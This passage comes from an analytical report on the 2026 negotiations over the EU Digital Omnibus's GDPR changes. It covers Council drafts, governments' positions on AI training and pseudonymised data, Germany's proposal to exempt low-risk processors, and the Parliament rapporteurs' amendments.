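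Berjon agrees that uncertainty favours established companies, which can treat it as a cost of doing business, but uses this to argue against most of the Commission's data provisions. A start-up can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that the courts may overturn in four years, which could happen to the Commission's definition of personal data. Stan reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) that by July industry was calling the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

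The Council's rule on pseudonymised data may help small developers more than the article on AI does. A start-up that holds only a hospital's coded scans may fall outside the GDPR. But a platform with names, photographs and location histories for millions of people may well be able to identify the patients, and would then have to comply in full. A large company could try to avoid this by putting the scans in a separate subsidiary with no access to its other data. Whether that works would depend on how strictly the EDPB's guidance treats information held elsewhere in the same group.

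## How governments and Parliament have divided over the text

Germany already wanted to loosen the GDPR before the Commission made its proposal. Shortly beforehand, noyb published a Council document with the positions of nine governments, and all except Germany opposed completely reopening the law, according to Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR*. Czechia would accept only highly targeted amendments, while Estonia and Austria saw no need for amendments for the time being.

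Eleven months later, governments agreed a mandate that contains an article on AI and a new rule on pseudonymised data. Germany had asked for both but reportedly voted against the mandate.

### The drafts of February to June

A working party of national officials goes through a proposal like this line by line, and their ambassadors in Brussels deal with whatever the officials can't settle. The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency writes the compromise drafts. Cyprus held the presidency from January 2026 and Ireland from July.

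Cyprus's first draft, circulated on 20 February, left out the Commission's new definition of personal data, as reported in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The regulators had advised against the definition ten days earlier, and few governments had wanted to reopen the GDPR. The lack of an impact assessment also made the Commission's text harder to defend. The Council of the EU records in a note of 1 June that many delegations had repeatedly complained about this, especially over the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) described the February draft as a step back from the brink, but still called for the whole proposal to be rejected.

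| | February draft | June draft | October mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised data | A recital on guidelines from the EDPB | Article 29a, partly based on *EDPS v SRB* | Article 25a, with limits on passing data on |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Unresolved | A recital only | Article 88bis |
| Browser signals | Unresolved | Deleted | Not included |

The browser signals were still in the May draft. Cyprus then asked the ambassadors whether to keep them, pointing out that no other part of the proposal offered users a concrete simplification. The ambassadors met on 8 June, and the next draft left the signals out.

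Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) collects fourteen governments' comments on that draft. Germany could not accept the text and warned that Chancellor Merz might raise the draft's "lack of ambition" with other leaders that week. It wanted Article 88c restored, arguing that a recital on AI would work only alongside an article. Czechia's position had changed considerably since the previous autumn. It now thought the GDPR changes did not go far enough for AI development and considered the return of Article 88c essential, because universities and industry saw it as a practical measure.

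The Netherlands strongly supported leaving the article out. The Dutch lower house had adopted a motion against using personal data for AI training without consent, so the government had little room to compromise. Finland was content with the recital but could have accepted an article with the changes the regulators wanted. It cared most about the definition of personal data. If that stayed intact, Finland would accept a 96-hour deadline for breach reports and a lower burden of proof for companies that refuse access requests, though it disliked both. Offers like this may explain why the definition was kept but the 72-hour deadline was not.

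Industry was unhappy with the direction of the talks. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, from a coalition that included technology and medical device companies, urged governments not to make the proposal less ambitious. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) made a similar appeal on 24 June, two days before the ambassadors were due to meet. Cyprus had a draft mandate ready by then, but agreement took another four months.

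### What changed under Ireland

The rule on pseudonymised data in the October mandate closely resembles a text that Germany and Sweden proposed in June, which also excluded processors and limited passing data to anyone able to identify people. That limit probably helped the wording succeed. Portugal worried that coded data could travel through several companies until it reached one able to identify people, and it praised the Swedish proposal for addressing this. The proposal therefore met some concerns of governments that wanted relief for companies and of some that wanted stronger protection. Poland had suggested that pseudonymised data always remain personal, but that some duties be lighter for a company that couldn't identify anyone. That would have avoided the sudden change in a developer's obligations when it shares a dataset, but the mandate doesn't do this.

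Ireland also restored the article on AI. noyb attacked a leaked draft of it in *KI* (2026). By 2 October, Ireland had added a reference to the right to object, as several governments had requested. Ströbele Romero describes the camps at that point. The population shares in the table are approximate.

| Governments | Position in early October | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia, Estonia | Sceptical of the AI article | 13% |
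| Poland, Czechia, Sweden, Denmark | Wanted further changes to the proposal | 14% |
| Germany | Wanted further changes and pressed hardest for them | 19% |

Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real data, which they would then have to anonymise. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology.

Governments did not divide into these camps on every subject. Poland and Czechia opposed the stronger protection of trade secrets that Germany wanted. The Netherlands, which had resisted the AI article, asked for the browser signals to be restored, while Denmark welcomed their removal.

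To adopt a text, the Council needs the votes of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments with more than 35% of the population can block it. The sceptics were far from a blocking minority, but Germany and the four governments that wanted more change had about 33% between them, so one more medium-sized country could have given them one. The outcome depended on the other 18 governments, including France and Italy. In June, France had asked for only a few changes to the GDPR part.

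### Germany's plan to exempt "low-risk" processors

In late September Germany stopped a vote on the mandate and introduced its own proposal, according to a Politico report that Ströbele Romero cites. The proposal would exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR entirely. The German government had announced the idea in July as part of a domestic reform package, with a new category of "low-risk processors". The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in a headline at the time that the governing coalition wanted to exempt 99% of German companies.

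The GDPR already adjusts some duties to the level of risk. A bakery with a list of regular customers, for example, rarely has to carry out an impact assessment. The German plan would have gone much further. An exempt bakery would not have needed a legal basis for using the list, or had to show customers what data it held about them. It could also have given the list to an AI developer without a legal basis, although the developer would still have needed one unless it was exempt too.

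Much would have depended on how the law defined low risk. Company size is a poor measure of risk. Clearview AI was a small start-up when it copied about three billion photographs from the web to build a face-recognition system. A test based on what an organisation does with data would be fairer, but every bakery and sports club would then have to assess its own processing, the kind of work the plan was meant to spare them. An exemption this broad would also be open to challenge under the EU Charter, which protects everyone's personal data no matter who holds it.

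Observers thought Germany's plan unrealistic, and some of its allies in the Council didn't support it. Kaljurand, who leads the work in Parliament with Salla, said publicly that she hoped governments would reject it, and they did not adopt it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the data protection part of the mandate matches the compromise of early October. Germany's intervention therefore seems to have delayed the agreement by a few weeks without changing the GDPR's scope.

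### Who voted for the mandate

Reports conflict on Germany's position in the vote on 21 October. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Two days after the vote, noyb wrote that governments had approved the AI article "with the support of Germany". *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), published by the campaign group LobbyControl, names Germany and Ireland as backers of the technology companies' lobbying campaign.

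No published Council record seems to settle how governments divided over the text. The Council publishes the results of formal votes on laws, but it doesn't normally do so when ambassadors agree a negotiating mandate.

Both accounts could be right if noyb meant that Germany supported the AI article, not the whole package. Germany's written comments from June clearly support the article. But Germany had other reasons to reject the mandate, including the lack of an impact assessment for the cookie rules and the four-month wait before websites may ask for consent again. The report that Germany voted no is probably correct, because it is more specific than noyb's remark and fits Germany's complaints. The comments don't show whether lobbying influenced Germany's position, as LobbyControl suggests.

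If the three governments did vote no, they probably had opposite reasons. Germany thought the text changed the GDPR too little, while Austria and Estonia had said before the proposal that the GDPR needed no changes. The three countries have about 21% of the EU's population, which is too little to block the text.

### Two rapporteurs and more than 1,500 amendments

Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) leads for the civil liberties committee, and Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) leads for the industry committee. Salla ran Meta's EU affairs office in Brussels before her election to the Finnish parliament in 2023.

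Kaljurand and Salla disagree about the purpose of the reform. At an event in late September, Kaljurand ruled out compromises on data protection and said she couldn't imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights. A day later, Salla called for a real deregulation agenda and accused the social democrats of not wanting to change the GDPR at all. But she would prefer European companies to use European data rather than simply opening it to everyone, and suggested including the data in trade talks with the United States so that American companies would at least have to pay for it.

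The joint draft report of 25 June was already a compromise, and it kept most of the civil liberties committee's safeguards. Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments, which the two rapporteurs were still working through in early October.

noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 of these, the ones on the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. noyb judged whether each amendment would raise or lower privacy protection, and whether it would simplify the law. A group's privacy score is the number of amendments that raise protection minus the number that lower it. The table uses the counts published by GDPR-OMNIBUS, noyb's website for the ranking, and leaves out the smallest group and the members without one.

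| Political group | Lower protection | Raise protection | noyb's score | Share that raise protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 25 | +17 | 76% |
| The Left | 12 | 24 | +12 | 67% |
| S&D | 25 | 37 | +12 | 60% |
| Renew (liberals) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 49 | 24 | −25 | 33% |
| ECR (conservatives) | 89 | 25 | −64 | 22% |
| EPP | 248 | 24 | −224 | 9% |

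The EPP's score is low partly because its members tabled so many amendments. The last column corrects for that, and the groups stay in almost the same order, so the ranking seems to reflect a real political difference.

noyb's scoring is still a campaign tool, because noyb opposes the proposal, graded the amendments itself and labels members "privacy offenders". An amendment that moves a deadline counts as much as one that removes a right. The scores for individual members are less reliable than those for groups, because everyone who signs an amendment gets the credit or blame for it. Five members of the Patriots have identical scores of −20, evidently because they signed the same batch. Salla's score is −35, from 43 amendments that noyb thinks would lower protection and eight that it thinks would raise it.

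Amendments also don't show how Parliament will vote. When the Commission published the proposal, S&D, the Greens and The Left planned to reject it and Renew was divided, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The article raised the possibility that the EPP would pass it with the far right, as it had a law on companies' duties in their supply chains. After the 2024 election, the EPP and the three groups to its right had 375 of the 720 seats. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left had 312, so they need votes from the EPP or elsewhere to win.

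But the EPP would need nearly all the Patriots, who had 84 of those 375 seats, and some far-right members want stricter limits on AI than the EPP does. Salla may therefore find it easier to agree on a moderate text with Kaljurand than to build a right-wing majority for every article.

### The timetable and the widest gaps

In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. The Digital Omnibus will miss that deadline because Parliament expects to adopt its position only in February 2027. The negotiations made little visible progress in November. On 20 November, the newest item in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus* was a report on the proposal's effects on workers, not on the negotiations.

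If Parliament keeps to its timetable, the trilogue could begin in the spring. Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, would then negotiate for the governments. Greece would follow in July if the talks were continuing.

Until Parliament votes, the best comparison is between the Council mandate and the two committees' drafts. They seem furthest apart on four subjects:

- **Online tracking.** Governments dropped the browser signals and added exceptions to the consent requirement, while the civil liberties committee's earlier draft would strengthen protection against tracking.
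- **Access requests.** The mandate would make some requests easier to refuse, while the joint draft largely keeps the existing safeguards.
- **AI training.** Governments want an article on legitimate interest. Kaljurand opposes weakening data protection, and Salla wants companies to have freer use of data.
- **Data sharing.** The joint draft adds rules on data intermediaries and more oversight under the Data Act, while governments have favoured lighter rules for intermediaries and wider protection for trade secrets.

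The disagreement over AI could end before the trilogue starts. If Salla's side wins the vote in Parliament, both institutions will want an article on legitimate interest and will mainly have to agree on its safeguards. If Kaljurand's side wins, governments may have to give up the article to keep their rule on pseudonymised data.
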